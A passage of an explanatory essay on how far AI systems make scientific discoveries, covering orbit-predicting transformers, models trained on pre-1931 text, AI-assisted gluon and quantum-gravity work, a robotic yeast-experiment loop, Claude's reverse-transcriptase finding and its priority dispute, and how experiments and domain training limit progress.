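### From orbits to Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity, a force that also governs tides and falling apples. An astronomer can use either description to predict where a planet will be next month. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits also learns Newtonian gravity.

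They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on simulated solar systems until it predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further on a different task, which was to give the force on a planet. They supplied some correct examples and looked at how the model filled in the rest. Newton's law makes the force

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

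where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the model had learned to represent orbits in these terms, the new task should have been easy.

The transformer predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also ran a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. The program recovered Newton's law from the forces predicted by a comparison model that had the true masses and positions. When it was run on the transformer's forces, it produced strange formulas that differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

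Accurate prediction did not lead to the law of gravitation because training rewarded the model only for predicting the next position correctly. A planet keeps following the same ellipse, so the model could continue the curve without representing the force that bends it, and could use different shortcuts for different kinds of system. The model also had less evidence than Newton, because its training data included no falling apples or tides, so it gained nothing from a law that also covers them.

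The team gave a similar task to three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with some of the forces included in the prompt. These models also failed to apply Newton's law, although it was certainly in their training data. Newer models might do better, but the result shows that a model can be trained on a concept and still not use it when it would help.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that a few changes to training make a large difference. They had a transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to the earlier positions so that it would learn to tolerate small errors in its own predictions. The model then represented the orbits as ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also hid all but the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces.

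The last change works because a model that sees only the two latest positions, $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, cannot fit an ellipse to them. It has to use something like

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions and $a$ is the planet's acceleration. If a planet moves from 0 to 3 along some axis, the first two terms carry it on in a straight line to 6. If it actually arrives at 5.5, the acceleration accounts for the missing 0.5. A model that has to get this right every time has to learn how the acceleration depends on where the planet is, and that is Newton's law up to a factor of the planet's mass.

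So predicting can lead to the deeper law under the right restrictions. But Liu and colleagues chose the restrictions knowing that in Newton's mechanics the future depends only on the present position and velocity. Boden's objection to BACON, that its programmers had told it what sort of pattern to look for, applies here too. A system working on an unsolved problem would have to find the right restrictions itself.

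### Models that have read only old text

*The Industrialization of Research* proposes testing this directly by giving a system the science of 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a version in which the system is given knowledge only up to 1911 and has to discover general relativity.

The 1905 version is harder to mark than it looks, because much of the mathematics was already in print. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published equations relating the measurements of a stationary observer to those of one moving at speed $v$. The one for time is

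$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Lorentz treated $t'$ as a mathematical aid and kept a single true time for the whole universe. Einstein took it to be the time that the moving observer's clocks really show, so that a clock passing at 60% of the speed of light advances 8 seconds while ours advance 10. A model could therefore write down the right equations by repeating Lorentz. To pass, it would have to give up universal time and explain why, and no experiment of the day could have told a marker which of the two interpretations was correct.

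Several groups have trained models on old text, though mostly for other purposes. Göttlich, Voth and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models for historians, the earliest of which was trained only on text up to 1913. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. Given a few examples in the prompt, talkie can write very simple programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years after its training text ends. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it wrote a decoding function that shifted them back. This counts against the third premise of the argument from training data, although the prompt already contained example programs.

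Michael Hla came closer to the proposed test. In 2026 he trained a small model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with the experimental results that led to quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers suggested that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly.

Two problems make such successes hard to interpret. The first is that later knowledge leaks into the training data. Old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes, and archives misdate some documents. Despite filtering, talkie can still give a few facts about the Second World War. Its developers also used a present-day Claude model to judge its answers while training it to hold a conversation, which may also have introduced modern ideas.

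The second is hindsight in the prompts. Physicists in 1900 knew of many unexplained results and could not tell which mattered. Suppose there were a thousand, and a prompt presents the three that led to a revolution. There are about 166 million ways to choose three from a thousand, so the choice alone counts for about 27 bits on Gowers's measure of how much a hint helps. Picking the best of a thousand answers by comparing them with Einstein's papers adds another ten bits. A fairer test would give the model the whole archive without pointing to any puzzle, and its designers would decide what counts as a pass before reading the answers.

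A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1905 than developers use to train a current model, so a system could fail because it was trained on too little data to reason well.

### A formula for gluons

In February a model made a contribution to theoretical physics that specialists could check. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists calculate an *amplitude*, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. Each gluon spins in one of two directions, labeled plus and minus. Physicists had long assumed that when exactly one gluon is minus, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation.

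Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists had found an exception for special arrangements of the gluons' momenta. These arrangements are possible only in a spacetime with two time directions or if the momenta are complex numbers. The result therefore does not predict a new event in a real particle collider, although NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* says it shows that interactions once thought impossible can occur. The physicists wanted a formula for any number of gluons. They worked out the cases up to six by hand but could not simplify the complicated expressions they got.

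GPT‑5.2 Pro, a model then available to the public, simplified the expressions and proposed a general formula. A stronger internal model at OpenAI then proved the formula in 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Proposing the formula was like noticing that 1, 1+3 and 1+3+5 equal 1, 4 and 9, and guessing that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. The gluon pattern was much harder to spot because it was hidden in long expressions until the model simplified them.

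The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand. They confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds the amplitude for many gluons from the amplitudes for fewer. They also checked how it behaves when one gluon's energy approaches zero, where a known theorem restricts the answer. A wrong formula would be unlikely to pass both checks.

Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who works at OpenAI and is one of the paper's authors, calls this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger says he felt at one moment that he was working with a creative person, but adds that this is "all psychological." He had deliberately chosen a problem that he could state clearly and that had resisted a joint effort. People supplied the exception to the old assumption, the question and the notation, and the models produced the formula and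 the proof. This is exploratory creativity in Boden's sense, and the formula did not require a new concept.

In a later case that went a little further, Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI, used GPT‑6 Astra to work on how to define the particles of the Standard Model on a grid of points without spoiling the symmetry of the weak force. Martin Lüscher had done this in 1998 for a simpler kind of force. Craig proposed a way to extend Lüscher's result and, after several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts, arrived at a proof he describes as led by Astra. Woit points out in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never written about this subject. Astra gave him expertise he lacked, but the strategy began with him and Lüscher.

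### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model would count as generally intelligent if it worked out quantum gravity and could explain its reasoning. Deutsch said he thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Fourteen months later a physicist at OpenAI published a proposed theory of quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT‑6 Astra.

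Physicists have quantum theories of the forces other than gravity. To quantize gravity, they usually treat it as small ripples in a fixed background spacetime and call the quanta of these ripples *gravitons*. This works at low energies, but more precise calculations give infinite answers that physicists can remove only by adding new constants to the theory. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) tries to quantize gravity without a fixed background.

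He starts with a *causal diamond*, the region that a signal from one event can reach and from which a signal can still reach a second event. Its boundary consists of two cones of light rays that meet at a surface called the corner. Einstein's equations constrain the data on these cones, and he solves those constraints before bringing in quantum theory. He then turns the remaining data into quantum operators. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds by summing over the possible quantum states on their shared boundaries.

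He claims that these sums are always finite, that a diamond of limited size has a finite number of independent states, and that the theory gives the known formula for black hole entropy, including a correction that others had found by different methods. He also claims to recover Einstein's equations as an approximation, with the first quantum correction.

One calculation in the paper shows how an infinity can disappear. It concerns a pair of gravitons that appears and vanishes on one of the cones, and the answer is

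$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-2ik/s}}{k^2},$$

where $s$ is the area of the corner divided by four times the Planck area (the natural unit of area in quantum gravity), and larger values of $k$ stand for shorter wavelengths. The exponential always has size 1 and the sum of $1/k^2$ never exceeds 1.65, so the answer is finite. The usual method expands in powers of the strength of gravity first, which means replacing the exponential with $1 - 2ik/s + \dots$. The second term then contributes

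$$-\frac{i}{s^3}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k},$$

and this sum grows without limit, though slowly (the first million terms add up to about 14.4).

The algebra is correct and easy to follow, but it is weak evidence that the theory cures gravity's infinities. Chandrasekaran chose both the starting state, which produces the factor $1/k^2$, and the phase $e^{-2ik/s}$. With that starting state, the sum would be finite for any phase. He mentions the collision of two gravitons, the standard example of these infinities, but this calculation is about something simpler.

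In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) assesses a paper by a serious physicist and concludes that it doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He thinks the classical part looks sound. But there is more than one way to solve the constraints before quantising what is left, and he expects different choices to give different quantum theories. He also proposes three checks for any theory of quantum gravity.

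| Check | What Chandrasekaran offers | Oppenheim's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give the entropy of a black hole by counting states? | The known formula and its correction, from a sum over interior states called a trace | It does not count states, and the proof that there are finitely many assumes that the trace is finite |
| Does the physics stay the same under any change of coordinates? | A rule that the amplitudes must obey | He assumes the rule without showing that any theory can satisfy it |
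| Does it reduce to general relativity? | A derivation of Einstein's equations for states close to a classical spacetime | The derivation uses an energy operator that he never constructs |

The two seem to disagree directly on the second check, because Chandrasekaran claims in an appendix that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms he sets out. His paper supports the critics on another point. His argument that an ordinary starting state has any chance of fitting inside a diamond of limited size relies on an estimate he calls "a heuristic" in a footnote, and he describes the result as strong evidence, not proof.

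Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against them. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. He admits that he did not check every detail, so the tally deserves less weight than his own objections. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that he also defends a rival theory, and adds that the proposal covers only empty space and offers nothing that anyone can measure today.

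Woit dismissed the preprint as "worthless slop" in the comments on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. When a reader replied that it seemed clearly written and well explained, Woit answered that he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims and none had worked out. That base rate is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it can't show what is wrong with this paper. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, was struck by the amount of work in the preprint, which he thinks would once have taken years.

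Even if the theory turned out to be right, it would be hard to credit Astra with the theory's concepts. Chandrasekaran says in his acknowledgements that he and the model developed several of the calculations and proofs together over many months, using about 400 million tokens. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) describes an October talk about a different paper, in which he explained how he works with AI agents. The scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter. The agents work out calculations, try other approaches and revise arguments.

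Much of the framework was also already in the literature. In *Quantum geometry of the null cone*, Wieland (2024) quantised gravity on a light cone without a fixed background, used a clock defined by the gravitational field, and found that area comes in discrete steps, as Chandrasekaran does. But Wieland treated only one special class of gravitational waves. *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026), which appeared four months before the preprint, makes partial progress toward the same goal using small disturbances.

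The best candidate for a new idea is Chandrasekaran's use of his clock, which measures how far light travels along the cone before it reaches the corner. Gravitational waves change the reading, so an upper limit on the reading also limits the waves inside the diamond. He argues that this makes the number of states finite. In his description of the collaboration, he doesn't say whether he or Astra had the idea.

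### What would show that a system had formed a concept

A complete record of the work could settle who introduced an idea. If the 400 million tokens of Chandrasekaran's exchanges with Astra survive, someone could look for where the limit on the clock first appears and check whether his prompts had already suggested it. They would then have to search earlier papers for the same idea.

It is harder to tell a concept from a trick that works once. One way is to ask whether a new definition makes other results shorter. If it takes $c$ bits to state and saves $d$ bits in each of $m$ results, the total saving is

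$$m\,d - c.$$

If a definition takes 200 bits to state and shortens only one proof by 30 bits, it adds 170 bits overall. If it shortens the proofs of twenty results by 30 bits each, it saves 400 bits overall, and researchers have a good reason to learn it. These results should come from problems that played no part in forming the definition, because almost any definition will help with the problem that inspired it.

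Mathematicians could try this now. The Lean code for the Riemann proof presumably contains many intermediate definitions, some of which may be new. A program could add each one to Lean's library and measure whether proofs of unrelated theorems become shorter. This test would miss concepts that are useful mainly for suggesting new questions, but it would not depend on whether anyone thought the machine was creative.

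A physics theory also has to agree with observations that its creators did not already have. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity as an example. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that starlight would bend round the Sun by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. The black hole entropy in Chandrasekaran's preprint is more like Mercury's orbit, because Chandrasekaran and Astra knew the answer they needed and could revise the theory until it gave that answer.

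Altman's version of the test also requires the system to explain its reasoning, and *The Industrialization of Research* gives a reason to keep that condition. It describes a future in which machines produce theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can follow, much as grandmasters cannot always explain a chess engine's moves. Other AI systems might build on such a theory. Physicists could use its predictions, but they could not use its concepts to ask new questions or tell when it was about to fail.

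## Learning from experiments

In an empirical science, an AI system can't test its guesses by the million, because experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. A biologist who wants to know whether a nutrient protects yeast from a poison has to grow the yeast, which takes most of a day, uses up materials and gives a slightly different number each time. By contrast, a computer can check a proof written in Lean quickly and cheaply, and anyone who repeats the check should get the same answer.

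Suppose a system has 2,000 hypotheses and 100 of them are right. If experiments detect 80% of the real effects and give a false positive for 5% of the wrong hypotheses, they support 80 right hypotheses and 95 wrong ones. Repeating the 175 positive experiments leaves 64 right hypotheses and about five wrong ones. This removes most of the false positives, but it takes another 175 experiments and raises the number of missed real effects from 20 to 36.

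Repeating an experiment helps guard against random error. As King points out, nature may be hard to understand but isn't trying to deceive anyone. Repetition doesn't help if the same fault, such as a mislabelled bottle, affects every attempt. It also doesn't show that an effect has the cause the researcher had in mind. To show that, she needs a *control*, a comparison that differs only in the supposed cause.

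### One cycle of experiments on yeast

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The senior author is King, who led the work on Adam. Like Adam, the new system studies baker's yeast, and it grows its cultures with Eve, the robot that followed Adam.

The system starts with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as which chemicals harm a strain that lacks a particular gene. A program searches these facts for patterns that many strains share and writes each pattern as a logical rule. It found 735 rules, one of which picks out strains that cope badly with lithium.

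The system then compares the rules with older measurements of amino acid levels in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. A regression estimates which rules are associated with high or low levels of each amino acid. This produced 1,933 testable predictions about 16 amino acids. For example, strains that cope badly with lithium tended to contain little arginine, so the system predicted that extra arginine would help yeast survive lithium. The prediction could easily be wrong, because a missing gene might lower arginine and weaken the cell against lithium through separate mechanisms.

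At the next stage, agents based on GPT‑4o, a language model from 2024, draft several plans for testing a prediction and choose the best. A person checks the chosen plan for safety. Another agent turns it into a machine-readable protocol, and software checks the protocol against the original hypothesis. If the protocol fails this check, the agent tries again, up to three times. The system also picks a control, an amino acid that had no link to the rule in the data. If the control protects the yeast as well as arginine does, the benefit may come from any extra nutrient.

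Robots then mix the liquids in a plate of small wells and grow the yeast for 20 hours, measuring how cloudy each well becomes. Afterwards they extract the contents of the cells and pass them to a mass spectrometer. Leaving out the terms for the control, the statistical model is roughly

$$\log A = b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 N + b_3\,T N,$$

where $A$ is the total growth over the 20 hours, $T$ is 1 if the poison is present and 0 if it isn't, and $N$ is the concentration of the added nutrient. The system is looking for the interaction $b_3$. If $b_3$ is zero, the nutrient changes growth by the same percentage with or without the poison.

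The test showed a clear interaction between arginine and caffeine. Caffeine alone cut yeast growth by 53%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% for each millimolar (a unit of concentration). If these effects were independent, yeast with caffeine and one millimolar of arginine would reach about 45% of normal growth. The fitted interaction lowers this to about 37%. The control, alanine, also made caffeine more harmful, but less than arginine did. At five millimolar, alanine cut growth by a further 32%, compared with about 65% for arginine under the same model.

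### What the yeast experiments confirmed

Brunnsåker and colleagues report results for nine hypotheses. They counted an effect as specific to the nutrient if the control did not produce it to the same extent.

| Result | Nutrient and stress |
|---|---|
| Predicted effect, specific to the nutrient | Arginine and caffeine; glutamate and spermine; aminoadipate and formic acid |
| Opposite of the predicted effect | Glutamate and formic acid; glutamine and acetic acid; lysine and concentrated sugar |
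| Little or no clear effect | Arginine and lithium; proline and lactic acid; proline and formic acid |

So the experiments confirmed a third of the predictions. Each hypothesis also assumed that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells. Of the three successes, only the arginine and caffeine test met that condition, so on a stricter count the experiments confirmed one in nine. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine without building up, and the team suspects that the cells turned it into another compound that caused the effect. The system chose its first tests from the predictions with the strongest support in the data, so the untested ones would probably do worse.

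In the formic acid experiments, a failed prediction led to a new one. After glutamate had the opposite of the predicted effect, a second regression ranked compounds by how closely their levels in the cells tracked growth in formic acid. The system based a new hypothesis on aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. The robots found that aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, with growth about 7% higher per millimolar than if the two compounds had acted independently. The team says nobody had shown this before.

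This result is less secure than it sounds. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that saturation may have affected the measurement. Suppose each compound alone reduces growth to 20% of normal. If their effects were independent, the two together would reduce it to 4%. But if the starting cells already account for 6%, the reading can't fall below that, and the combination will look protective even if neither compound protects against the other. The measured level of aminoadipate inside the cells also moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

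People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, moved files between computers that were not on the same network, and reviewed safety. They also limited the system to testing whether adding one compound changes resistance to one stress. In early trials, the language models confused directions and conditions when a hypothesis combined several stresses, though newer models might not. In *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, from The Brighter Side of News, King says people are still essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

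### A repeat pattern beside a known enzyme

Anthropic's biologists gave their agents a much less specific task. The company formed a biology group with its own laboratory in spring 2026 and announced the group's first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The agents' search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biotechnologists already use some of these enzymes to study RNA and edit genomes.

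In microbes, the gene for a reverse transcriptase often sits next to a partner gene and DNA encoding short RNAs, so a biologist can look at the neighbouring DNA for clues to what the enzyme does. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why this is hard to automate. Ordinary software finds relatives of known systems and sorts them by features that people chose beforehand, so it misses oddities that those features don't describe. Experts can notice them by reading the DNA, but the databases hold billions of proteins, too many for people to check.

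According to Scripps News, the biologists asked Claude to search a large database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the agents examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20. They used about 210 million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

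One agent reading raw DNA found a long series of repeats beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the arrangement with known systems, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and filed a report for people to review. Each repeating unit is about 200 DNA letters long, and a partner gene lies nearby. Most examples come from bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but the repeats, the partner protein and the idea that all three belong to one system were claimed as new. Anthropic named the system ART (array-associated reverse transcriptase).

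The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences in their own DNA. They copy the fragments into short RNAs, which guide a protein to cut matching viral DNA.

Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work on ART. They found large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate short pieces, in *Staphylococcus* bacteria during infection by a phage. This makes it less likely that the repeats are meaningless DNA, but it doesn't show what the RNAs do, whether the enzyme copies them or whether the phage needs them. To find out, biologists could delete the repeats and see whether infection changes, or purify the enzyme and test which RNAs it copies. Until someone does such experiments, the comparison with CRISPR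 rests on the arrangement of the DNA and the production of short RNAs.

### Whether the finding is a discovery, and whose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected ART could be a new gene-editing mechanism. Other biologists thought this was premature. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part. Bonnie Berger of MIT similarly said in TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* that scientists find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often but have trouble working out their function.

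The history of CRISPR supports her. Biologists first saw its repeats in 1987 and took about twenty years to understand them. Regulators first approved a treatment based on CRISPR in 2023. An observer in 1987 who called the repeats a new gene-editing mechanism would have been right by luck, since nobody then had evidence for it. But somebody had to notice the repeats before anyone could study them, and ART may turn out to be important in the same way. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, called the ART finding "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further work.

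It seems fair to describe ART as a discovered pattern with an untested hypothesis about its function. If so, the agents did more than filter data. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told Scripps News that the agents received a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting, which he considers a real change from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset. He also said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

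Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. Anthropic had named the RNAs and the associated protein as Claude's key contribution, but Mestre told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that his group had identified both more than a year earlier. The group had not published its work, but he had used Claude while preparing it, and he raised the possibility that the information had reached the model.

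Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work" describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre's claim to priority, because he doesn't say that he had published. An agent's literature search can't find unpublished work. If Mestre is right, Claude found something that was new to the literature but already known to some specialists. His account also gives Berger's argument some support, since Mestre's group had spent four years on these systems without yet publishing.

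Whether the agents found ART independently is a separate question. Mestre thinks Anthropic's search most likely involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six people behind the report are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The biologists knew reverse transcriptases were a promising place to look. Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts in the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the biologists also told the agents to look for repeats. If they did, much of the central idea was theirs, but if they only asked for interesting enzymes, ART is a good candidate for an independent result, even if another group found it first.

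### Other systems that use laboratory results

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems from other developers that divide the work in different ways. Google's Co-Scientist has separate agents that propose, criticise, rank and refine hypotheses, and a supervising agent that assigns the work. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse laboratory data, so that an experiment's results can change the next hypothesis. Co-Scientist's ranking can improve a proposal before anybody tests it, but it may still place a persuasive but wrong hypothesis first. Robin's design adds laboratory evidence, which the agents could not have produced by arguing with one another.

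Protein design gives a clearer measure of success, because a laboratory can test whether a designed protein binds to its target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. Between 22% and 35% of its designs bound, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%, though the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins. The report had not been peer reviewed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

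These figures are better evidence of skill than a single success would be, because they include the failures. But the task was narrower than the ART search. People chose the targets, mostly standard ones that protein designers had studied extensively, and everyone knew in advance what a good result would be. A protein that binds its target may still fail as a drug, because it may not change what the target does or may harm the patient.

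### How far experiments limit the speed of research

If experiments take up a large part of a project, faster reasoning can only do so much. Suppose they take 70% of the time and everything else takes 30%. If experiments become $x$ times faster and the rest becomes $r$ times faster, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.7/x + 0.3/r}$$

times faster. With instant reasoning and unchanged experiments, this is $1/0.7$, or about 1.4. A ten-month project would still take seven months. Reasoning that is merely ten times faster already gets most of that gain.

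| Change | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ten times faster | 1.37 |
| Instant reasoning | 1.43 |
| Instant reasoning, half the experimental time | 2.9 |
| Instant reasoning, experiments 3.2 times faster | 4.6 |
| Instant reasoning and both changes to experiments | 9.1 |

Faster analysis speeds up a project less when experiments take most of the time. Anthropic says its agents did in 21 hours the kind of analysis that would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If that saves three months at the start of a five-year effort to understand ART, it shortens the whole effort by only about 5%.

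A system can learn faster by choosing more informative experiments. If exactly one of 16 compounds protects yeast from an acid, finding it by testing them one at a time takes about eight experiments on average. Testing mixtures takes only four, if each mixture contains a different, well-chosen half of the compounds, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 possibilities. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the system needs at least seven or eight experiments on average to be nearly sure. This method also assumes that the compounds don't interfere with one another, which is often false in biology. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect that larger versions of their system will have to select hypotheses strictly to learn as much as possible from each run.

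The yeast system already avoids some experiments by reusing old data. When it predicted that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, its database had results for proline from the aminoadipate test, where proline was the control. Those results contradicted the prediction, so the system could give it a low priority without growing any yeast. Better proposals also save experiments. At the usual success rate for protein binders, a laboratory has to test about seven to ten designs for each one that works, compared with three to five at Claude's rate.

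Parallel laboratories save time when the experiments don't depend on each other. Growing one plate for each of the 1,933 yeast predictions would take about 4.4 years one after another, or 20 hours if the laboratory could grow them all at once. But a second round that uses the first round's results takes another 20 hours, however many robots there are. The aminoadipate test was in a second round like this, because nobody could have chosen the compound before seeing the earlier data.

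Some of the equipment for this exists. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, in which agents design and run DNA experiments from a single prompt, using more than 20 types of instrument. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that people only restock the chemicals and service the machines, and that the system ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster. The table above uses that figure as an illustration, but it would not apply to every experiment, because better scheduling can't make cells grow faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists many other steps that robots have taken over, including measuring out materials, assembling DNA and moving cultures between bioreactors.

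But robots are still poor at improvising. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that biology needs a robot that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that from what he has seen, we aren't close. AutoDNA is evidence against the broadest version of this view, but its tests involved established kinds of DNA work. Investigating ART would probably require procedures that nobody has written down yet.

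Simulation can cut the number of experiments much further if it is accurate enough. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a simulation correctly rejects 90% of the bad ones but also rejects 20% of the good ones. The laboratory then has 135 candidates to test instead of 1,000, but it misses ten working drugs. If testing time falls in proportion, experiments that took 70% of the project's time now take about 9% of the original total. If reasoning is also instant, the project can run more than ten times faster. Such a simulation depends on earlier experiments that measured how the molecules behave, so it works best in well-studied areas. Little about ART can be simulated yet, because nobody knows which molecules the enzyme and its RNAs act on.

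These calculations cover only how long one project takes. A system that needs little compute to reason can also run hundreds of projects at once, working on others while one culture grows. A field could then produce many more results each year even if each one took almost as long as before. Running projects in parallel helps less with a foundational advance that needs a long chain of experiments, each designed using the results of the last.

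## Training a model in a research domain

The yeast system and the agents that found ART both ran on general language models, which had learned most of their biology from public text. A research group that wants a model specialised in its own field can train a general model further, build a separate model from raw data, or give a general model documents and tools without retraining it. Each option takes time or money, and next year's general model may do the job without it.

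### Continued pretraining on a field's literature

In continued pretraining, developers keep training a finished model to predict the next token, but mostly in papers and textbooks from one field. They hope it will learn facts, terms and patterns of argument that are rare in general text.

In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) describe making AstroSage 70B, an open model for astronomy, from Llama 3.1 70B, a general model Meta released in July 2024. They trained it on about 250,000 preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some textbooks. This took 168,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and fine-tuning took another 43,000. They then blended its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) with those of Meta's chat version of Llama, in a ratio of 85 to 15, so that it would follow instructions better.

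De Haan and colleagues tested AstroSage on 3,846 multiple-choice questions from review articles kept out of its training data. It got 89.0% right, compared with 82.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, so specialisation removed more than a third of the errors. But by the end of 2025, OpenAI's general model GPT‑5.2 scored 89.4% on the same questions. Most of the questions test recall, and de Haan's team found that letting models reason before answering rarely helped.

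Continued pretraining can also make a model worse. *AstroLLaMA* (2023) reports an earlier attempt, in which training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 300,000 astronomy abstracts lowered its *perplexity* by 30%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so a lower number means better prediction. But when Pan, Nguyen and Ting (2024) tested the AstroLLaMA models on astronomy questions in *AstroMLab 2*, the models did worse than the original Llama 2. Training had made them better at predicting abstracts, which is a different skill from answering questions. Better training text reversed part of the decline, and a 70-billion-parameter model could gain from the same kind of training.

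### Fine-tuning on worked solutions

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on questions paired with good answers, which makes it more likely to write similar answers. The answers may come from experts or from a stronger model. Fine-tuning usually requires far less text than continued pretraining, and it is better for teaching a model to use what it knows than for teaching it a field's whole literature.

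Many projects combine the two. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes Prospero, a model that Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA specialised in inertial confinement fusion, where a driver such as a powerful laser compresses a capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. The developers started with a general 49-billion-parameter model from 2025, trained it on 17 billion tokens of scientific documents, and then fine-tuned it on about a million worked questions, some 180,000 of them about fusion. Fusion scientists reviewed 650 of the fusion questions, rewrote many and kept only 450.

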